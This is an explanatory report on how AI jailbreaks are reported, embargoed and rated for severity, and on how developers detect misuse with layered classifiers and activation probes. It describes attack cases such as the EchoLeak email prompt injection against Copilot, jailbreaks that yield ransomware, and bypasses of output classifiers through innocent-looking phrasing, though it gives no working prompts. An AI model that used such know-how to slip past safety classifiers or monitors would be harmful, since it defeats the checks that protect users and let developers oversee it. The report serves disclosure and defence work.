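Reports sent to CERT/CC go into VINCE, its online platform for disclosure cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC analysts and a specialist AI security team at the same institute review each report. If it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built products on those developers' models. McIlvenny says the reviewers will be able to examine a flaw across platforms, issue CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes, which are public advisories.

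CERT/CC can't force anyone to fix a jailbreak. Its usual threat to publish after 45 days is weaker here, because publishing the prompt might hurt the public more than the developer. CERT/CC could still name the developer in a public note and say that the problem remains unfixed, without including the prompt.

CERT/CC announced that CISA, a US government agency, would launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026, and require all reports to CISA to go through it after November 17. People can still use the older VINCE to reach CERT/CC, but CISA may not act on reports sent there, so reporters who want it to act must also use VINCE-NT.

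### How much of the routing works

At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues explained that for the others, the site produced a list of recipients and a file for the reporter to download. Carnegie Mellon University says the connection to VINCE has been built. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and said it depends on developers choosing to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design it, but that doesn't commit them to act on the reports they receive. Our researcher should therefore not assume that all four companies have received the report, and would be wise to contact them separately as well.

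It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI gets jailbreaks fixed faster. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. Security researchers did try early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped the team remove confusing questions.

If the site becomes popular, it may also attract a lot of useless reports. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports that specialists expect it to be hard to filter these out and to find bodies with enough authority to validate the rest. Jailbreaks make the filtering harder because a trivial rewording can look like a new discovery. The security researchers consulted on the design suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording.

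CERT/CC's analysts may have little time to spare. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counts an average of 174 new CVE records a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. The US government's new AI clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, also discloses flaws through VINCE. It handles ordinary software flaws that AI systems discover, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, so it does not fill the gap for jailbreaks. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) consider the government's promises for it overblown, but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

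### When an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier

In 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and files. An attacker could send someone an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and leak private data to the attacker. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Aim Security called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft assigned it CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers.

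A plain jailbreak, such as a user persuading Copilot to write ransomware, would normally get no identifier, although it involves the same hosted product as EchoLeak and a model doing something its developer forbids. The difference is that EchoLeak let an outsider take someone else's data.

Flaws in products that run on the developer's servers now receive vulnerability identifiers more readily than they once did. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that identifiers for hosted services were rare, but EchoLeak received one even though customers had no patch to install.

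Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability also depends on what the model can access. Cattell and colleagues point out that prompt injection may not be a vulnerability in a basic chatbot but can be serious in one with access to email or a calendar. An earlier flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, got an identifier because an attacker could use the model to run code on someone else's machine.

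A case from 2019 is closer to a jailbreak. Researchers found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector, which relied on machine learning, without breaking into anything or stealing data. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the flaw, but the flaw did not receive a CVE identifier. CERT/CC could publish a similar note for a serious jailbreak. This would give researchers and developers a common reference, even if the organisations that assign CVE identifiers continued to leave jailbreaks out.

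OpenAI already takes part in the CVE Program but leaves jailbreaks out. Bringing in more AI companies, as CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik called for in April 2026, would therefore not be enough to get jailbreak reports to every developer affected.

### Who should coordinate developers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can already share information about jailbreaks under an agreement the forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse as well. CNAS proposes a standing process run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and its National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems.

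| | Frontier Model Forum | Independent clearinghouse | CAISI and NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first from an outside researcher | The developer the researcher contacts | The clearinghouse | The government |
| Who else learns of the jailbreak | Other members, if that developer shares it | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time | Other US agencies and, presumably, the affected developers |
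| Who controls publication | Mainly the developers | The clearinghouse, under a limited embargo | The government |

The Forum is probably the quickest way to share a working prompt, since the recipients have engineers who can use it immediately and they all want to keep it secret. But an outside researcher depends on the first developer to pass the jailbreak on, and a developer that isn't a member may never hear about it. The members could also keep a finding from the public indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much members use the channel. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether members share every serious jailbreak or almost none.

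The clearinghouse would take reports all year and notify every affected developer at once. It would also help developers share fixes, such as by securely hosting examples for training their classifiers. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish with credit and would pay them from a fund supplied by the developers. No single developer could bury a report, though the clearinghouse might be reluctant to embarrass the companies that fund its rewards. Fixed publication deadlines and several sources of money would reduce this risk.

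The clearinghouse's identity checks could also deter some people from reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to verify everyone who submits one, whereas Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report anonymously to developers. Checks make sense before giving someone access to other people's jailbreaks or paying them, but they make less sense for someone who only wants to report one, because the developer needs the information whoever it comes from.

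Under the CNAS proposal, the two agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants and test it on models across the industry, including those that the researcher who reported it never tried. The agencies would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Government specialists can judge some dangers, such as those from weapons, better than most private organisations can.

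However, the agencies would also decide what the public could learn, and CNAS proposes no deadline for that decision. The NSA spies on foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so it might have a use for a jailbreak in a foreign company's model. Researchers in other countries might not want to report to the NSA. I would therefore give the agencies copies of serious reports and a role in testing them, but leave publication to an independent body that had to explain any delay.

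Other bodies may still take on part of this work. El Destape reports that a US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. The Linux Foundation has presented SAFE, a platform for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). A database of past incidents can help developers learn from each other, but a jailbreak that still works needs to be reported privately first.

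### How long the embargo should last

A jailbreak is harder to keep secret when more organisations know about it. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 percent with four recipients and 33 percent with 20. It therefore makes sense to send the full prompt only to those who can test or fix the jailbreak. FLARE-AI is designed to allow this, with technical details going to developers and only the public information going to incident databases.

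Developers will also finish their fixes at different times. If the researcher publishes the prompt when the first company has fixed it, attackers can use it on the other three, but waiting for all four lets the slowest company delay publication. Setting a common date, with short extensions for companies that can show progress, keeps any one company from blocking publication. A fixed period has some precedent in AI. Researchers at Google who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

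For ordinary software, the case for long embargoes is getting weaker, because keeping the written details of a flaw secret for another month after a patch protects users less than it used to. Once a vendor releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack people who have not yet installed the patch. AI makes this faster. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel and combined them to gain full control of a machine, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Working backwards from a patch should usually be easier than that, because the patch shows where to look.

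A hosted classifier gives attackers less to study, because the developer changes it on its own servers and attackers have no new code to compare with the old. They see only that a prompt that used to work now fails. They can still learn something by trying variations, but they have to try them against the repaired system. The UK's AI Security Institute developed an attack of this kind in February 2026 that needs only the model's responses.

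This suggests a fairly short embargo on disclosing that a hosted model had a serious jailbreak, perhaps the 30 to 45 days that Anthropic now plans to give software vendors. Developers could add a temporary block in that time even if retraining took longer. The prompt itself should stay secret until every affected developer has blocked it and someone has checked that simple variations fail too. Downloaded copies of open-weight models stay vulnerable, so waiting for a complete fix makes no sense for them, but an embargo can still give the developer time to protect its next release and warn people the jailbreak might put at risk.

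## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

How long people should keep a jailbreak secret, and how fast the developer should fix it, depend on how much harm it can do. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports in a month. It takes one day to fix each of 99 trivial jailbreaks and 60 days to fix the last, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The average fix time is only about 1.6 days, even though attackers could have used the one dangerous jailbreak for two months. A response target is therefore of little use until the developer has decided which reports it should apply to.

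Developers also can't treat every report as urgent, because stricter safeguards turn away legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier it trained to block the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic complained in the same post that without an agreed standard for severity, developers don't know which findings to work on first and governments don't know when to act.

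Anthropic roughly sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks only get through requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because they limit what the attacker can do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk fields. An attacker who wants to shut down one hospital needs only one method that works, so breadth alone is a poor measure of severity.

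Counting jailbreaks doesn't measure their severity either. After the testing organisation FAR.AI reported many universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of the model's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but Shah is right that a total doesn't show what the jailbreaks unlocked.

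### Why CVSS fits badly

The standard severity score for software, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, captures the "principal technical characteristics" of a vulnerability. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, whether they need an account, and whether a victim has to click on something. Other questions cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and, as CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* shows, in other systems the attack affects. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers too, so that others can see how the analyst arrived at it.

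The answers to these questions are not very useful for a jailbreak. The attacker reaches the model over the internet with an ordinary account, and no victim has to click on anything. The analyst has no damage to the model or its data to record, so the score is zero whether the model wrote a rude poem or working ransomware.

The analyst could instead count the damage the ransomware might later do to other people's computers. Then almost any jailbreak that produced ransomware would score high, even if the ransomware worked less well than what criminals can already download.

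### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale starts with how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, which CVSS doesn't measure. The July 2026 draft scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
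| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough, or the first or second try works |
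| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that only a highly skilled prompter can use might still produce attacks that would impress a professional hacker. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

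Unreliable output reduces how much capability an attacker gains from a jailbreak. If a jailbroken model lists 50 suspected flaws in a program and only three are real, an expert could test all 50, but a novice would not know how. The model has therefore replaced little of the expertise the novice lacked.

If capability gain is zero, the grader stops and records the jailbreak as CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level from 0 to 4, where 1 is low, 2 medium, 3 high and 4 critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

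Anthropic published the detailed rubric for each axis and the table that converts sums into levels only in image form, so the text of the post does not give the number of points that makes a jailbreak critical. Drupal, a system for building websites, uses a similar sum for its software flaws and lists the bands in *Security risk levels defined*. A flaw can get up to 25 points, with 0 to 4 counting as not critical, 5 to 9 as less critical and 10 to 14 as moderately critical.

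The provisional level is a floor. Graders can raise it if they think the rubric understates the risk, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A particular output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in software that many people use.
- The developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, because it exploits a basic ability of the model.
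- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed jailbreaks.

The first reason is needed because a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero on the breadth axis, even if that vulnerability is in software that most banks run.

Another drawback of adding the scores is that a jailbreak with a small capability gain that is broad, easy to use and public can outrank one that gives an expert something new but is hard to operate. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers of CVSS version 4 sorted 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons of the groups to rank them from least to most severe, instead of relying on a simple sum. CJS could use the same method on a much smaller scale, since it has only four scores to combine.

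The discoverability axis can also give conflicting scores. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in five minutes and reports it privately. The jailbreak could score zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, or it could get the maximum score because someone else could probably find it just as quickly. The higher score seems safer, since the reporter's discretion doesn't stop others from finding the jailbreak.

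### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging component that many Java programs use. Oracle described the flaw as easy for an attacker to exploit with network access and no login.

Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model into finding the Log4Shell flaw. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something they could not get elsewhere, so its capability gain is above zero and the grader goes on to score the other three axes.

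In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model, which finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the grader stops and records CJS-0, even if the prompt is public and works every time. The model does the same thing in all three versions, but the tools it is compared with have changed.

The CVSS base score of Log4Shell, by contrast, does not fall as scanners improve. This is reasonable because CVSS rates the flaw in the company's software, and a company that still runs the old version of the component is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. CJS rates how much the jailbroken model helps someone who wants to exploit that flaw.

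Most real cases will be less clear than Log4Shell. For example, one rival model might find a flaw in only one attempt out of ten, at a cost of several thousand dollars. A well-funded gang could already afford to find the flaw this way, but a teenager could not. Anthropic compares jailbreaks with "publicly deployed resources", but its text doesn't specify how cheap or reliable those resources must be. The grader would have to decide whether the rival model counts, and that decision could determine whether the jailbreak gets a level at all.

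### Where CNAS would disagree

CNAS published its own criteria in June 2026, a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale, and meant them for US government agencies. It proposes judging a jailbreak by four qualities:

- Universality is whether it works for a single prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for one reply, for a whole conversation, or for long tasks that the model carries out by itself.
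- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, given what people could already obtain.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

The CNAS criterion "unlocks" is close to Anthropic's "capability gain", and "diffusion" is close to "discoverability", but CJS has no separate axis for "depth". The CNAS criteria cover biology and other fields, whereas CJS covers only cyberattacks. CNAS does not give a formula for combining the four judgements or say that a low result on one should end the assessment.

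CJS and the CNAS criteria can lead to different ratings for the same jailbreak. For example, a prompt posted on a public forum might get a model to work unsupervised for hours, scanning any company's network, trying known attacks and writing up the results. If free tools and older models do all of this equally well, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. An official using the CNAS criteria might well call it serious despite its low rating for what it unlocks, because it works for many requests, lasts through long tasks and is available to everyone.

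CJS is better for deciding whether the developer should fix this jailbreak immediately, because attackers would lose little if it stopped working. But the CNAS criterion of depth points to a danger that a hasty grader could miss. If the prompt keeps the safeguards off for hours, someone might use it for a harder task that older models can't do. Before giving a score of zero, the grader should therefore test what else the technique unlocks, rather than score only the output included in the report.

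### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, the main development since July. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to CJS, Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether the company helped write the framework. Anthropic's page still calls CJS an early draft.

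The Forum's four components are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two make up a severity rating and the other two a likelihood rating, and these add up to a final rating from low to critical. Separating severity from likelihood is useful because a severe jailbreak that almost nobody can find needs a different response from a mild one that is widely known.

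A zero for capability gain means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy this as a service, so a jailbreak that provides the same attack would score zero. The score would be higher if the model's attack were better than those for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, and it expects developers to deal with such cases under their ordinary policies.

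At the other end, a three means that the jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards. This definition is awkward for a weak model, because a jailbreak might remove every safeguard and still give the attacker nothing that better tools don't. That jailbreak would fit the descriptions of both zero and three. Comparing the model with existing tools first, as CJS does, would give it a rating of zero.

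The Forum also limits how far the other scores can make up for a small capability gain. With a simple sum, a jailbreak scoring 1 for gain and 3 for everything else would get 10 points. One scoring 3 for gain, 2 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery would get only 6, even though only this one lets an attacker do something new. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should keep the first jailbreak from scoring higher than the second.

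The Forum advises against relying on the framework yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test this version on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026.

### Scales built for other purposes

0DIN, which pays researchers for flaws in AI models, puts more weight on how far a jailbreak spreads. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula for a score from 0 to 10:

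Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects for which the jailbreak works. The fourth, fidelity, is how much of the forbidden content the model's answers contain. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80 percent fidelity. The terms come to 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, for a score of 6.95.

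Unlike CJS, this formula gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but it has no term for how dangerous the content is. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists subjects ranging from chemical and biological threats to copyright violations. Suppose a jailbreak extracts perfect instructions for a chemical weapon, but works on only one vendor of five and two models of ten, and cannot be adapted to other subjects. It would score 3.8, well below 0DIN's example, which might involve nothing worse than song lyrics and illegal drugs. The score could help a researcher show that a technique is widespread, but it would be a bad way for a developer to decide what to fix first.

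OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that the system had reached version 0.8 and covers jailbreaks along with other problems, such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents (models that can take actions as well as answer questions). The system focuses on agents first.

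Kumari reports that Microsoft, too, thinks people should judge a jailbreak incident by its consequences, such as access to private data, and not by the technique alone. This makes sense for a company deciding how worried to be about its own systems, but it is less useful to a developer assessing a new report, because the worst consequences may not have happened yet.

### Developers as their own graders

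Developers who score jailbreaks of their own models have the same conflict of interest as those who grade bounty submissions in private. A Resilient Cyber post compares this to software vendors running their own vulnerability scoring systems, and favors having an outside body such as OWASP run the scale. The post's writer helped found OWASP's scoring project, so he has a stake too. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is also wary of Anthropic's ambitions. The Forum's framework shares control among several developers instead of one, which does not remove the conflict of interest.

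The CJS formula protects against some kinds of bias, because a developer can't lower the total after adding up the points. The developer can still choose low scores at the start, and the score for capability gain matters far more than the rest. If the developer sets it at zero instead of one, the jailbreak drops out of the scale, however broad or easy it is.

Outsiders can check this choice more easily than most. Anthropic concluded that the reported bypass of Fable 5 was minor and named less capable models that had found the same vulnerabilities, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anyone with the original report could give those models the same task. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but its agreement adds little support because it admitted knowing very little about the specifics. An independent grader with access to the evidence would settle the question better than a different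 formula would.

### A baseline that moves

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question for the industry. The difficulty is particularly clear in cybersecurity, where today's advanced capability may become common defensive practice, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

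Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's score can fall while the danger to the public rises. If a careless company releases a powerful model with almost no safeguards, the scores of jailbreaks that unlock the same abilities in other companies' models drop towards zero. The lower scores are still correct in one sense, because CJS measures the benefit of fixing one jailbreak, and fixing these would now achieve less. This makes CJS unsuitable for measuring how dangerous AI has become overall.

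Counting another company's jailbroken model as an available tool would be harder to defend. If a prompt worked on two models, each company could say that attackers could already get the same help from the other, and both could record a gain of zero. Graders should therefore not count a capability as already available if attackers can get it only through an unfixed jailbreak.

Each score should also be listed with its date and the tools the grader used for comparison. Later readers could then tell whether a jailbreak scored zero because it was trivial or because other models could do the same thing at the time. FIRST set a good precedent by requiring CVSS scores to come with the answers used to calculate them.

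### Whether graders would agree

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether independent graders give the same jailbreak the same CJS level, or the same rating under the Forum's framework. This is a serious gap because the scale is meant to help companies and governments that disagree.

Raters might disagree even about breadth. In 2025, Anthropic described the most worrying universal jailbreaks as ones that get detailed, accurate answers to the majority of questions in a field. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of harmful requests, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The Forum gives its top score for scope to a jailbreak that works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. A jailbreak that gets detailed, accurate answers to 60 percent of requests, including some for malware and some for finding vulnerabilities,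 would meet Anthropic's and the Forum's criteria but not FAR.AI's.

More concrete descriptions would help. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which measures the cyber abilities of language models, grades an output by what it enables and how much work remains before an attacker could do damage. At the lowest of its four levels, the output only shows that a flaw exists, for example by crashing a program, and an expert would still need major new research to exploit it. At a higher level, the output gives the attacker something clearly dangerous, such as access to a company's internal network services, but still needs further engineering. If two graders can't decide how much work is left, they ask what level of practitioner could finish it. Graders are more likely to agree on the level of practitioner than on whether an output "significantly accelerates" experts.

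Agreement between graders would not prove that their scores were right, because comparing graders doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested a severity scale for agents, with levels based on the worst action an agent took. A panel of leading AI models largely agreed with the levels that a fixed set of rules produced from the agents' logs. But the models all tended to misjudge chains of actions that became more serious step by step, such as sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the record.

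### What a single score leaves out

Chains also complicate the rating of jailbreaks. One jailbreak might get a model to find flaws in a program, and another might get it to turn a known flaw into an attack. Each could score low alone, but an attacker could use them in sequence to break into a system. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise the level in such cases, but only a grader who knows about both jailbreaks can do so. If the first works on one company's model and the second on another's, both companies may miss the connection. An organisation that receives reports about many models would be more likely to spot it.

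CJS also has no axis for whether a jailbreak works on other developers' models, and it treats difficulty of fixing only as a reason to raise the level. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends considering both, along with severity and how easily attackers could scale up the jailbreak's use, before publishing its details. A jailbreak with a middling CJS level might therefore need a long embargo if it works on six companies' models and nobody knows how to fix it.

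CJS also doesn't account for what the model can access, which Resilient Cyber wants any jailbreak scale to include. For similar reasons, CISA has replaced the CVSS-based repair rules for US government agencies with a decision process called SSVC, and many firms also consult EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. There seems to be no equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks.

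None of the four CJS axes measures whether anyone is already using the jailbreak to cause harm. Anthropic seems to think this matters, because its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. Active use could justify raising the severity level, but the developer has to detect it first.

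## Detecting jailbreaks and misuse automatically

People who use jailbreaks to do harm don't report them, so a developer has to look for misuse in its own traffic. A popular service has far more conversations than its staff could read. Automated systems therefore do most of the monitoring and pass a small share of conversations to human reviewers.

### From the prompt to the ban

Suppose a criminal wants a hosted model to write ransomware and disguises the request with a jailbreak. A classifier checks the prompt before the model begins to answer, and blocks the prompt if it detects the request. But the classifier can only check the prompt, which the jailbreak may have made look harmless.

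If the prompt gets through, another check examines the answer as the model writes it. Ransomware code may be easy to recognise even when the request for it was well disguised. This check may also use the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally to produce each word. It can stop the answer partway through, but the user keeps any text already displayed.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. People with harmless questions still get an answer, without giving criminals more help than the weaker model would have given anyway.

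If the ransomware gets past both checks, the developer may still find it later by analysing stored conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why it helps to look at many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work, and each variation alone looks like an odd question. A spying or extortion campaign may consist of small tasks that each resemble ordinary programming.

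This analysis can lead to a review of the criminal's account. At Anthropic, a small group of approved reviewers can read a retained conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each access. A reviewer may find that the flag was a mistake, or that the developer should ban the account. A ban cannot take back the ransomware, but it stops the criminal from trying another jailbreak until they open a new account.

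| Layer | What it can see | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | The prompt | Before the answer begins | Block the request or send it to a weaker model |
| Output or activation check | The answer so far, sometimes with the prompt, and the model's internal signals | While the model writes | Stop the answer |
| Analysis of stored conversations | Many requests, sessions and accounts | Afterwards, for as long as the developer keeps the data | Flag a pattern or an account |
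| Account review | The conversations behind a flag | Once a reviewer is free | Clear the user, investigate further or ban the account |

### Why most alerts can be false

Three figures describe how well a detector works:

- Recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

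When harmful conversations are rare, a detector can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have very low precision. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million conversations are harmful. A detector with 95 percent recall flags 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1 percent, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Its precision is 95 divided by about 10,095, or 0.9 percent, so more than 99 percent of its alerts are false.

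Raising recall barely improves precision. If the detector caught all 100 harmful conversations, precision would still be only 1 percent. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 percent instead would raise precision to nearly 9 percent.

The developer can also run a second check on the alerts. Say this check keeps 95 percent of the true alerts and 1 percent of the false ones. About 90 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises to about 47 percent. If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, total review time falls from about 840 hours to 16. However, the developer misses five more harmful conversations, which lowers recall across both checks to about 90 percent.

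This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, which they often won't. Both might wrongly flag a nurse's question about overdoses because it mentions a lethal dose. If the second check kept 20 percent of the false alerts instead of 1 percent, about 2,000 would remain and precision would be 4 percent.

The precision a developer needs depends on what it does with an alert. Sending 10,000 harmless requests to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but banning 10,000 innocent customers would be much worse. It therefore makes sense to block requests on weak evidence but have a person check before closing an account.

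### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025, Anthropic published an influential design for the checks made during a conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of rules about what the model may discuss. For chemical weapons, the rules allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but forbid advice on obtaining restricted chemicals.

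The researchers trained the classifiers on artificial requests and answers, which a language model without the usual refusal training wrote to fit each rule. They then created more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known kinds of jailbreak. They also included many harmless requests so that the classifiers would not learn to flag everything about chemistry. With this method, a developer that notices a new danger can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for someone to misuse the model.

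The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

To test an early version of its classifier, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a programming error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The error was in the software around the classifier, which had itself worked, so a developer needs to test the whole system.

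However, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the early version refused too many harmless requests to be usable and needed a lot of computing power. An improved version increased computing by 23.7 percent and raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests it refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. But the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the stricter version, so they don't show how well the improved version would have resisted the same testers.

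Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

### The January 2026 successor

The output classifier in the first design could not see the question, so some jailbreaks got past it by making the model phrase a harmful answer in a way that looked innocent by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Testers found fewer than half as many serious flaws per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50 percent more compute.

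The researchers then reduced the compute required by checking in two stages. A detector that uses little compute screens every conversation, and a more accurate one examines only those that look suspicious. The first detector can raise more false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the low-compute detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

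One odd word can easily skew the score of a probe that evaluates an answer while the model is still writing it. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that only a run of suspicious tokens would count as harmful.

They also had to handle conversations that start innocently. For example, two conversations might open with the same question about garden fertiliser before one turns to explosives. Because the training label applies to the whole conversation, ordinary training would teach the probe that the opening is 50 percent likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe rated harm most likely, so it could treat the fertiliser question as harmless and raise its estimate when the subject changed.

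If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange classifier examines the conversation too, and the system combines their raw scores:

Final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × exchange classifier

Combining the two methods works well because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on a set of jailbreak attempts, the two methods' results agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers. They still agreed to some extent, so multiplying the two error rates as if they were independent would underestimate the combined system's error rate.

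Anthropic ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal.

| | First generation, early 2025 | Successor, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | A probe on all traffic, then a probe and exchange classifier together |
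| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on live traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of queries |
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours on a stricter early version, with no universal jailbreak | About 1,700 hours, with one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak |

The 0.05 percent may include some real attacks, so it is not quite a false positive rate. But nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05 percent. A service with 10 million queries could still mistakenly refuse up to about 5,000 of them.

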